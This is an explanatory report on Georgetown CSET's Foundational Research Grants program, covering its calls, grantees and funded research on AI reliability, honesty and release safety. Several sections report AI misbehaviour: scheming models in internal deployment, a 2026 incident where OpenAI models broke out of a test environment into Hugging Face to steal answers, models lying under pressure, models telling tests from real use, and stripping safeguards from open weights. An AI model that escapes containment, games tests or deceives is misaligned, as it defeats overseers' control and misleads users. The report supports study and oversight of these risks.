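# Georgetown CSET's Foundational Research Grants

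## What the program is and how it chooses projects

Foundational Research Grants (FRG) is a grant program at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. CSET studies how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect national and international security, and writes mainly for policymakers. CSET opened in early 2019 within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), according to Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019). Its first head was Jason Matheny, who had previously run the US intelligence community's research agency, according to *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019), which Muehlhauser wrote on the funder's behalf.

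CSET's own fellows and analysts do most of its research, but through Foundational Research Grants it pays outside technical teams, because some policy questions depend on technical facts that policy analysts are badly placed to establish. For example, an official deciding whether a language model may ever help run a power grid needs engineers to determine whether anyone can show that the model is safe enough.

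On its program page, CSET lists four areas of interest:

- AI assurance, meaning the production of evidence that an AI system is safe enough for its intended use. FRG wants to know whether methods will emerge that suit large general-purpose systems, and how fast.
- Technical tools for outside scrutiny of privately held AI systems. Letting outsiders in can expose users' data and the developer's trade secrets, and FRG is interested in how well privacy-preserving software and hardware features can ease that problem in practice.
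- The risks and regulation of frontier AI, which is CSET's term for general-purpose systems at or just beyond the current cutting edge.
- Security and nonproliferation, which here means helping developers to keep unauthorized people from getting at their systems or using them.

Helen Toner directs FRG, with support from Andrea Guerrero. Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before CSET and later sat on OpenAI's board. She is now also CSET's executive director. CSET still called her the interim director in April 2026, but her biography no longer included "interim" by August.

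The program page gives no founding date for FRG. *Call for research ideas*, the 2023 CSET document that opened the first public round, describes FRG as "a new grant program". Toner's job titles are consistent with this, since CSET called her Director of Strategy in March 2022 and Director of Strategy and Foundational Research Grants by 2024. The program had started by June 2023, when a grantee announced its funding.

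### From first submission to award

CSET begins each public FRG round with a "call for research ideas," which invites project proposals on one stated question. It has issued three calls and used the same four stages for the first two, in 2023 and 2024.

A team first sends an expression of interest of one or two pages, and doesn't have to settle the project's details at this point. A small table lists the lead researcher, other key people, the host institution, a rough cost and a duration. Three short texts follow, covering the goals (up to 200 words), the approach (up to 200) and relevance to the call (up to 300). CSET told applicants to tie the last text explicitly to the topics in the call.

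FRG's leadership then takes the unusual step of inviting some applicants to develop their idea over one to three informal calls. During these calls, staff can steer a technically strong idea toward the policy question before anyone writes the full proposal, whereas a scientific funder that relies on sealed proposals just accepts or rejects them. The drawback is that the people who help shape a project may also have a say in choosing it. CSET does not specify in either of its funding calls who the reviewers are or whether they come from outside the think tank.

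Selected teams then write a four- to six-page proposal that describes the scope, goals and milestones and includes a budget with a brief explanation. Reviewers judge it mainly on relevance to the call and technical feasibility and merit.

The published timetables ran as follows.

| Step | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest due | 1 August | 3 July |
| Informal calls end | 12 September | 26 July |
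| Proposal due | 24 October | 6 September |
| Final selection by | 5 December | 4 October |
| Days from first deadline to selection | 126 | 93 |

CSET's planned schedule for the second round was 33 days shorter than for the first. It cut 19 days from the informal calls and 14 from the final review, but still gave applicants six weeks between the end of the calls and the proposal deadline. There is no public record of whether CSET met the planned dates or how many teams applied.

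The lead researcher must be based at a university or a nonprofit research organization. CSET's second call, the 2024 *Call for Research Ideas*, welcomes institutions outside the United States but warns them of extra paperwork. Both calls cap an award at $750,000, though CSET said in 2024 that it was very open to much smaller sums, such as for a position paper. Projects in the first round could last 6 to 24 months and had to end by December 2025, so a team that wanted the full two years had to start almost as soon as CSET chose it. The 2024 call gives the minimum length as three months in one place and six in another.

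The cap includes a limit on indirect costs, the part of a grant that pays for the host institution's overheads (buildings, accounting, administration) and not for the project itself. CSET allows no more than 10%. Take an award of the full $750,000. If the 10% is a share of the whole award, the host can keep at most $75,000, and at least $675,000 goes to the research. Universities often quote overhead another way, as a percentage added on top of the direct costs $D$. On that reading

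$$D + 0.1D = 750{,}000, \qquad D \approx 681{,}818.$$

CSET's wording puts the 10% inside the award size, which favors the first reading, and the two differ by less than $7,000 anyway.

Having a limit at all matters more, though its effect depends on the applicant's own overhead rate. If a university normally added 50% to direct costs, for example, $750,000 without a limit would fund only $500,000 of research, $175,000 less than under FRG's rule. A host whose actual overheads exceed 10% must cover the rest from other money or decline the grant.

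### What CSET asked for in 2023 and 2024

The first call asked for research on whether anyone can assure the safety of general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings. CSET started from the observation that engineers have many ways to gather evidence that an automated system is safe, but designed most of them for either traditional software, which has a very different structure from a machine-learning model, or autonomous systems with a specific task in a specific environment, which engineers can test thoroughly under stated assumptions. Chatbots and coding assistants fit neither case. Users can ask them for nearly anything, so there is no list of situations to test against.

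Policymakers needed to know whether there is a clear path to using such systems where mistakes have serious consequences, or whether they should assume that this will be unwise for the foreseeable future. CSET treated this as a forecasting question. It said it would consider submissions arguing that the gap between small specialized models and large general ones will persist, that modest extensions of existing methods will close it, that only new approaches could close it, or that it does not exist. This range suggests that CSET did not favor one answer, although it doesn't show which answers the reviewers funded.

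The suggested topics have the same focus. Applicants could compare how dependable general-purpose systems will be in 10 or 20 years with today's standards for safety-critical equipment. They could ask whether a known failing, such as inventing facts, is an early problem that will disappear as the technology matures or a basic weakness of this kind of system. They could also study which existing testing practices will have to change, or develop new ones for large language models.

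CSET also said it was less likely to support work that only raises the best score on an existing safety benchmark (a standard test used to compare models), work on a single type of model, and general surveys of assurance methods. Such work was acceptable only if the team connected it to the larger question. Much academic machine learning research consists of benchmark improvements, which are publishable and easy to measure. But when a model improves from 80% to 85% on a robustness test, officials still don't know whether the remaining failures will ever go away.

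A year later, CSET chose a more concrete topic for its 2024 call: release strategy, or how a developer makes a model available. The options range from tightly restricted access to publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run and alter the model. CSET argued that developers face many decisions about release, though public debate had often reduced them to a choice between "open" and "closed". Developers also have to decide how to weigh risks and benefits beforehand, how to watch for abuse afterwards, and what to tell other companies or governments. There were few agreed practices for any of this, and general-purpose models added to the difficulty because it is hard to establish what such a model can and cannot do.

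CSET's other reason was that large companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were working out their answers in private. CSET commended their effort but pointed out that legislators and the public could not judge decisions whose basis they could not see. Tools that anyone could use would help outsiders hold the companies to account and help smaller developers make better choices.

The call had three groups of topics. The first was assessment before release, including of risks with no track record. CSET noted that responsible scaling policies, which tie a developer's safety measures to how capable its models become, gave no guidance on when publishing a model's weights is responsible, because the companies that had adopted them did not plan to publish theirs. The second group covered arrangements between open and closed release, such as remote audits, or ways to publish a model while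 making it harder to retrain for harmful ends. The third was monitoring after deployment and what a developer can do about misuse, particularly when the weights are already public.

CSET stated that the 2024 call aimed to produce new tools and frameworks, "not simply to produce commentary". But in the same document it also invited position papers, non-technical analyses and even "commentary" on the boundary between open and closed releases. The deciding criterion was whether the output connected to decisions that developers actually face. Still, the 2024 call clearly differed from the first, in 2023. A team could have met the first call with a well-supported argument that assurance is hopeless, and it is difficult to see an equivalent for the second.

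### The third call and the problem of internal deployment

The third call is titled "Risks from internal deployment of frontier AI models". Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often well before any public release. In July 2026, CSET's program page still marked this call "in progress" and the other two "closed". The page refers readers to a separate document for details and lists no dates, award cap or grantees for the call. These remain unconfirmed, as does the exact question CSET put to applicants.

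Grantable's directory entry, *Foundational Research Grants*, names the third call and lists funding of up to $1,000,000, a third more than the earlier cap. Grantable cites no source for that figure, so the entry is weak evidence for it without CSET's own document. Grantable last updated the entry on 23 May 2025, so the call had probably opened by then and had been "in progress" for about 14 months by July 2026. Neither earlier round was scheduled to take more than 126 days from first deadline to selection. Perhaps the "in progress" label means that funded projects are under way, or perhaps nobody had updated the page.

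*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025), written for Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, describes the problem with internal deployment, which it defines as making a system available only to the organization that develops it. Stix and colleagues argue that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that build them, where they may run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the versions customers later get. They also argue that companies have strong reasons to use these systems for their most valuable work, which is AI research. A company whose models speed up its research gets better models, which speed up the research further, so the leader can pull away from its rivals. Stix and colleagues expect this to tempt companies into releasing less, and think that some systems may never be released.

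Rules that take effect at release do not apply to such a system. Stix and colleagues focus on two ways this could end badly. In the first, a company unknowingly hands its research to a "scheming" model, which covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the model gains resources and influence over its successors unnoticed. In the second, the model does what the company wants, and the company gains enough capability out of public view to disrupt democratic institutions.

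Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test for scheming before internal use begins, set rules on which employees may use which systems, and have a dedicated team and a board supervise internal use. Companies would also share key facts about their internal systems with selected government agencies and draw up emergency plans with them. Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly include internal use. Regulators could therefore close part of the legal gap by interpreting the laws to cover internal use.

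In April 2025 the case rested largely on incentives and forecasts. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that people outside the companies knew little about internal use, and they could cite only modest early signs, such as AI writing more than a quarter of Google's new code. Since then, others have described the delay before release as routine. According to summaries published alongside *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the delay lasts months, and during that time internal systems may be well ahead of public ones in areas such as cybersecurity.

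On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most advanced public model, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Toner (2026) explained in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that OpenAI's researchers had given the models hard cybersecurity problems to measure their abilities, and the models tried to get a high score by stealing the answers. Once inside Hugging Face, they took thousands of actions over several days.

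Toner, writing as CSET's executive director, drew a policy lesson in line with FRG's third call. The US government had recently begun to require, in effect, that companies test their leading models before releasing them widely. Those tests are tied to a release date, and this model had none. No policy on frontier models required OpenAI to tell anyone about the incident either; the public knows because both companies chose to disclose it. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that most governments had so far balked at mandatory rules on developers' in-house safeguards. Toner's first proposal is that companies run their existing pre-release tests regularly, say every quarter, on the best model they have internally.

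Klonick (2026) read the episode differently, arguing in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that its real lesson is how self-serving hype pushes regulators toward the wrong fixes. There are also factual reasons not to rely too heavily on this one case. One of the two models was already public, so release rules could already have covered it. And the models escaped during a capability test, the kind of testing Toner wants more of. Outsiders would learn something useful from quarterly testing, namely which models a company has in-house, but it would not have kept these models inside their test environment. The company needs better containment for that, and FRG exists to fund research on technical problems of this kind.

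### Grants made outside the calls

CSET names nine grantees on the program page but does not give amounts or dates there, or say which call, if any, each one came through. Dates given elsewhere show that at least two did not come through the calls.

On 22 June 2023, the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Python programming language, announced CSET's support for its work on malware reporting in *Announcing the launch of PyPI Malware Reporting and Response project* (Mohanan, 2023). This support probably did not come from the program's first call, because expressions of interest were not due until 1 August and CSET planned to pick the winners in December. The announcement also does not mention AI, and the project has no evident connection to the assurance of general-purpose systems.

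The other case is a Stanford University study of how to measure the reliability of machine-learning models. FRG funded the study, according to CSET's summary of the results for policymakers, *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) submitted the technical paper on 20 July 2023, twelve days before the first deadline. They had already evaluated more than 500 models, so the work must have been under way for some time.

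FRG therefore also makes grants outside its calls, but how teams come to receive them is not public. CSET may have approached these grantees, or they may have approached CSET. The calls' written criteria may not apply to these grants. Two of the four areas of interest, external scrutiny and security, have never had their own call, so grants made outside the calls may matter more than the calls' prominence suggests.

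It also makes it risky to match the nine grants to calls by topic. The Stanford reliability study almost certainly did not come from the 2023 assurance call, though its topic fits. Peter Henderson's grant at Princeton University, for work on the safety of different release strategies, fits the 2024 call just as well, and CSET cited his earlier research in that call. The grant may well have come from it, but CSET does not confirm this on the program page.

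## Grants on whether AI systems can be relied on

Three of the nine grants on CSET's list funded research on how far people can trust an AI system's output. Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer at Stanford University worked on the progress and outlook for reliability. Tim G. J. Rudner, then at New York University, worked on uncertainty in large language models, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, worked on measuring and reducing deception. CSET lists no papers beside these grants, so a paper can be linked to a grant only through its acknowledgments or another CSET page. Such links exist for the Stanford and New York University grants.

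### Five properties that barely move together

The Stanford team split reliability into five properties. In CSET's summary of the work, they illustrate them with a model that looks for tumors in medical images:

- Accuracy on familiar data is the share of correct answers on new images from the same kind of scanner that supplied the training images.
- Robustness to changed conditions is how well that accuracy holds up on images from another hospital or another make of scanner.
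- Robustness to hostile inputs is how well it holds up when someone tampers with an image to fool the model.
- Calibration is the match between the model's confidence and how often it is right.
- Recognition of unfamiliar inputs is the ability to flag, say, a new type of tumor instead of guessing.

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) examined whether improving one aspect of a system's reliability also improves the others. It tested 521 image classifiers, including 287 trained for the study, on three tasks: recognizing 182 animal species in wildlife-camera photos, sorting satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, and spotting breast cancer in lymph node tissue. Each task included real changes in conditions, such as cameras, years or hospitals missing from the training data.

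Each property got a score from 0 to 1. Robustness to changed conditions is a ratio, so a classifier that is right on 80% of familiar images and 60% of images from new cameras scores 60/80 = 0.75. For unfamiliar inputs, the score is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. The overall score is the average of the five, which slightly overstates how good weak models are. A detector that guesses at random still gets 0.5, which adds 0.1 to the average, and a model that is equally inaccurate in familiar and changed conditions gets 1 for robustness.

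Corso and colleagues then compared the properties in pairs. They first subtracted the average for each family of training methods, so that a method that raises two scores at once could not create a false link between them. They measured each link with $R^2$, the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. Most pairs had an $R^2$ below 0.2. The one clear exception on all three tasks was that models that performed better under changed conditions were also better calibrated.

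Some techniques helped broadly. Combining several models raised the overall score by 0.12 on average, and starting from a model pre-trained on a large general dataset raised it by about 0.08. These figures compare the best model of each kind with the best ordinary model, so a developer can't use them to predict the result of a typical attempt. Only training on hostile examples consistently improved resistance to hostile inputs, but it reduced ordinary accuracy on the wildlife photos.

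In the policy summary, the team writes that adding edited copies of the training images gives no clear improvement in calibration, but in the paper they found that the best models trained with two such techniques improved most in calibration. The difference may come from looking at only the best models in the paper and all of them in the summary, but an official who read only the summary would get the wrong idea of the technique.

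The main policy conclusion still holds. Because a good score on one property is poor evidence about the rest, Corso and colleagues advise against a single test for reliability and want requirements to name the properties that matter for each use. The experiment supports that advice for image classifiers. Regulators can't use it to decide how reliable a system must be, because the team set no thresholds. The team points out that aviation standards can demand failure rates as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour, while some areas of medicine tolerate far higher rates when the alternative is also risky.

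The "outlook" half of the grant got less attention. The team suggests that more varied pre-training data may make reliable systems easier to build, but does not say which failures this would fix.

### When a language model should be unsure

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 80% confidence in each answer, and gets 62 right. It is overconfident by 18 percentage points. A real test covers many levels of confidence, so researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error:

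$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. If the same model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 55 right, the second gap is 5 points and the error is $(18 + 5)/2 = 11.5$ points.

A low calibration error does not guarantee that a model's confidence scores are useful. A model that answers 62% of questions correctly and gives every answer 62% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users decide which answers to check.

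In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) explained to policymakers why good uncertainty estimates are hard to get. A classifier must divide its scores among a fixed set of answers. If a bug has splattered across an envelope, a system that reads zip codes still has to output a digit. Adding a "none of the above" option doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can collect examples of everything that might belong there.

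Rudner and Toner reviewed four families of methods, and each has a gap:

- Developers can train a model to be unsure about selected odd inputs, but they can't select all of them.
- They can run several models and treat disagreement as doubt, but the models may all make the same mistake.
- Conformal prediction gives a range with a guaranteed chance of containing the right answer, but only while new data resemble the training data.
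- Bayesian inference replaces each of the model's fixed parameters with a probability distribution. Doing this exactly is infeasible for modern neural networks, and approximations lose the guarantee.

That explainer does not credit an FRG grant. Language models at the time did badly even on the simple version of the problem. Pawitan and Holmes (2024) found in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* that models had a strong tendency to overstate their confidence. When they prompted the models to reconsider, the second answers were often less accurate overall than the first.

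A mirrored copy of Rudner's homepage lists his grant as $700,000, close to the $750,000 cap, and dates it to June 2024. Expressions of interest for the second call were not due until July, so the grant did not come from that round. It could plausibly have come from the 2023 assurance call, if the award took about six months longer than planned. CSET also published the explainer in June 2024. At the time, Rudner was a non-resident CSET fellow and his co-author Toner was running FRG. CSET's program page does not describe how the program handled that overlap.

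The output with a confirmed link is a method for spotting unreliable long answers. Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2025), in *Embedding Trust*, started from the observation that a model which knows a subject tends to give similar answers each time, while invented details vary. Rudner credits FRG in the acknowledgments. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question $N$ times.
2. Use a second model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning as a direction in space.
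3. Measure how widely the directions spread.

For the last step, Bhardwaj and colleagues build a table of the similarities between every pair of answers, divide it by $N$, and take its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$. These are non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the answers spread over independent directions. The score is their entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

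$$\mathcal{I} = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

A higher score means less trustworthy answers. The score is 0 for identical directions and 1 for unrelated ones. If two answers have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is about 0.47.

To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues had three language models write answers of about 500 words on trivia topics, biographies and books. Another model split each answer into segments and checked them against Wikipedia. The spread score predicted the share of true segments better than every existing measure in the comparison. But the team left out two related methods, because one was numerically unstable on these answers and the other needed too much computation.

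They also tested how well the score separates topics with mostly true answers from the rest. On books, with answers from Microsoft's small Phi 3.5 model, the score ranked a random pair of topics correctly about 95% of the time. On biographies, with Meta's Llama 3.1, the figure was 90%. Scoring 20 answers took 1.8 seconds, compared with 302 seconds for the strongest established method.

The method has the same weakness that Rudner and Toner had described for groups of models. If a model makes the same false claim every time, its answers agree and the score is falsely reassuring. The signal also weakened for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini on trivia, because that model's answers stayed uniform in style even when they were wrong. The experiments don't settle whether newer models are also more uniform, but if they are, the method will work less well on the systems that officials care about most. The results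 also call for caution because language models supplied the truth labels. On two of the three datasets, those labels matched the majority verdict of repeated checks by other runs and models between 76% and 91% of the time.

An agency could still use the score to decide which answers a person should check first, but it should not treat a low score as a guarantee that an answer is correct. The score is not a probability, so each user would have to find a suitable cutoff.

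Rudner has since co-authored other work on the subject, though it is unconfirmed whether FRG paid for it. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the words a model uses to express doubt match its underlying uncertainty, since models often state false claims assertively. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) adapts temperature scaling, a correction that the Stanford team had also tried. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. For image classifiers, it generally improved calibration without changing the answers.

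### How a lie differs from a mistake

All the methods so far are designed to find mistakes. A model can also give a false answer when its other answers show that it has the right one, and an accuracy test won't reveal this.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test for this case in *The MASK Benchmark*. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, and the others at the data company Scale AI. The paper's subject closely matches the center's grant, but its acknowledgments do not mention FRG and CSET's program page does not link the paper to the grant, so FRG's role is unconfirmed.

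They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief, made so that someone will accept it as true. Whether a language model has beliefs is disputed. For the test, a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. Take the claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is true (it was 11.4%):

| Answer to neutral questions | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | Lie? |
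|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | Yes, though the statement is true |

The pressure comes from a realistic situation that rewards a false statement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, lists six kinds of situation, including prompts to invent statistics, to finish a draft that contains falsehoods, and to stand by an earlier lie. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the replies conflict, the model is treated as having "no belief" on that point, and its answer under pressure cannot count as a lie.

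Lying was common across 1,500 examples and 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Among 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Developers have since released much stronger models, so the individual percentages are out of date, but the finding that accuracy can rise without honesty is still important for policymakers. It means that a better score on a factual quiz shows only that a model knows more and isn't evidence of honesty.

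The correlation of −0.60 could partly reflect how often models gave consistent answers. Larger models did so more often, so they had more beliefs to contradict, which alone could raise their count of lies. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model could get a perfect honesty score by evading every question.

There is also a dispute about whether to call this lying. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter objected that the results might only show that more capable models are better at playing whatever role a prompt implies. Ren and colleagues partly answer this by asking GPT-4o afterwards, outside the role, whether it had lied. Its replies matched the test's result in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the model could tell the statement was false, but weaker evidence of intent, since an actor would also admit that a line was untrue. Ren and colleagues built the intent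 to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately. The distinction matters little to someone who acts on a false press statement.

Ren and colleagues tried two ways to make the older Llama 2 models lie less, but both models still lied often. Adding an instruction to be honest improved the honesty score by 12.2% for the smaller model and 8.8% for the larger. Training that pushed the models' internal activity toward patterns associated with honesty improved it by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively.

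### How far assurance has come

None of these papers settles the question behind CSET's 2023 call on assurance. Rudner and Toner did not expect a perfect solution to uncertainty in language models or any other kind of machine learning, because a system in use can always encounter conditions its developers did not foresee. But they thought the problem would gradually move from basic research to practical engineering.

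To find the missing reliability thresholds, Corso and colleagues proposed realistic challenge problems in which a machine-learning model is a crucial part of a larger system. Researchers would be free to build safeguards around the model, and their designs could show how reliable the model itself has to be. Regulators could then use those thresholds when writing requirements.

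## Grants on model release, outside scrutiny and incident response

The other six grants on CSET's list relate to decisions about what to do after measuring a model's weaknesses. These decisions range from whether a developer should release the model to how it should handle reports of malicious software.

### How much danger should stop a release

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. FRG gave Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman and Anthony Barrett, at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a grant to work on where those thresholds should be. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) thank the program for its support. The paper covers eight kinds of risk, from cyberattacks to mass job losses.

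One threshold that they work out in detail concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They draw the line at "substantial" help to an attacker, which is more than a study can barely detect but less than severe. A model crosses it if, at any stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

- It raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises experts' ratings of the attack plan, for accuracy or completeness for example, by at least 25 points out of 100.
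- In studies that measure people against experts in some other way, it closes at least half the gap between a novice and an expert, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

To test a model against this threshold, a developer runs a human uplift study. Participants write plans for a fictitious attack, some using only the internet and others using the model as well. Experts then grade the plans, and the difference between the two groups' grades is the uplift.

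Suppose the internet-only group averages 30 points and the group with the model averages 50. The uplift is 20 points, below the 25-point threshold. But if the margin of error runs from 12 to 28, the true uplift could be above 25, and Raman and colleagues would want a larger study. The choice of measure can also change the result. If the study compared participants with experts who scored 66, the same 20 points would close more than half of the 36-point gap between the internet-only group and the experts, and the model would fail.

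Raman and colleagues want testers to have a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because users can get around refusals. They also warn against comparing a new model only with those already on the market, because each release could then be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass.

The 25-point figure roughly matches a warning line that Anthropic used at the time. Anthropic's red line was higher, at the point where a non-expert reaches expert level. Neither figure is based on an estimate of how many attacks would follow, and Raman and colleagues say that no reliable estimates of that exist. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds, set low for safety. That is a reasonable way to choose a number under pressure, though someone who can write a high-scoring plan may still be unable to build a working weapon.

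An uplift study is also misleading if the model hides what it can do. Raman and colleagues therefore suggest, with less confidence, treating a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%), unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. They acknowledge that a model could pass this check by deliberately answering at random.

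No developer is confirmed to have adopted these figures. Newman, Raman and colleagues wrote in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (June 2025) that models had begun to approach the thresholds companies had set for themselves.

### Safeguards on models that anyone can alter

Raman and colleagues ask for a wider safety margin when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, since the developer can't monitor or withdraw the model afterwards. Peter Henderson's FRG grant at Princeton addresses this topic. His most closely related published work is *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), though FRG's role in that paper is unconfirmed.

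A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and block abusive users. Once the weights are public, it has to rely mostly on safeguards inside the model, and people who alter the weights can easily remove the usual safeguards. Other researchers had proposed safeguards meant to survive such changes. Qi and colleagues re-examined two of these proposals, mostly under the conditions in which their inventors had claimed they would work.

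Qi and colleagues found that small changes in how they ran the tests made the safeguards look much less effective, and some results contradicted the original claims. They also found that models trained to forget dangerous information often retained it in a form that was easy to recover, so a low score on a test of weapons knowledge was weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

They recommend narrower claims, such as those made for burglar-resistant safes. One common rating certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. A similar label for a model would show officials which attacks the developer had tried and how much effort went into each.

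The case studies cover two methods on fairly small models. Qi and colleagues accept that such safeguards may still make attacks harder and could improve. Henderson later co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) with Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, so he evidently did not consider the matter settled. For now, a developer considering open release would be wise to judge the model as if it had no safeguards.

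### What an auditor needs to see

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers from the evaluation group METR carried out the only outside investigation after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The paper credits FRG for its funding. The grant went to Percy Liang and Daniel Ho at Stanford University; Ho co-wrote the paper, and Liang gave feedback on it.

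Auditors can have different degrees of access to a model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, rank black-box access lowest, since it only lets an auditor send queries and read the answers. Some developers also reveal log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible output. Access to the weights is stronger still, because an auditor can use them to calculate the log-probabilities and see the intermediate numbers computed in the model's hidden layers, between input and answer.

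Because companies resist deeper access, Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. They used a small neural network, called a probe, to represent the auditor and trained it repeatedly with different amounts of each resource.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most | Benefit of seeing further inside |
|---|---|---|---|
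| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe | Cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect when a developer passes off the answer to one query as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Deeper access | Raised detection from chance, with gains even from the layer nearest the input |
| Detect a language model's lies | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer | Added 0.13 for the layer nearest the output, then 0.01 or less for each further layer |

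For the last two tasks, the score measures how well the probe tells bad responses from honest ones, and random guessing also scores 0.5. An auditor can estimate a gap between two groups from outside by sending more queries, because the gap is a difference between two average outputs. But swapped answers are designed to look plausible, and when the probe saw only the final prediction, it stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it had.

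In lie detection, access to one hidden layer could make up for having far fewer transcripts. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. A company could therefore keep most of its model's internals private and still allow a much better audit, at least for this kind of lie. For one of the four models, Mistral, extra data could make up for the missing layers, so a rule based on one model may not suit another.

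The probes did much worse on lies unlike those in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and adding training transcripts tended to lower it slightly. Goyal and colleagues suspect the probes partly learned to recognize traces of the instruction to lie, which would be missing when a model lies for other reasons. An auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so this result matters more for policy than the high scores do.

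The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each. The trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs, and an auditor could not know beforehand which run that would be. Goyal and colleagues did not test whether access to training data or the weights themselves would help. CSET describes the grant as work on auditing frontier models. The experiments provide a method for that, but not yet an access rule that a regulator could adopt. The paper appeared on 25 November 2026, so it has had little time to influence such a rule.

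### Querying data without receiving a copy

FRG also supported a way for outsiders to study private systems while the data stays with the company. The grant went to OpenMined, which makes free privacy software, for its work with the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. The Christchurch Call is a pledge by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. It followed the 2019 attack on two mosques in New Zealand, in which a terrorist killed 51 people and live-streamed the shooting. Members wanted to know whether recommendation algorithms steer people toward such content, but the companies held the evidence.

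OpenMined's answer was a program called PySyft. A case study on the UK government's website, *OpenMined: Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, describes how it works:

1. The company sets up a PySyft server in its own cloud and connects the data or internal tools that it is willing to open to questions.
2. An outside researcher receives mock data with the same structure as the real data, and uses it to write and test analysis code.
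3. The researcher submits the code, and the company reviews it.
4. The server runs the approved code on the real data.
5. The researcher receives only the result, with some random noise added to protect individuals.

The noise follows a rule called differential privacy. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ by one person's record. A method $M$ satisfies the rule if, for every set of possible results $S$,

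$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

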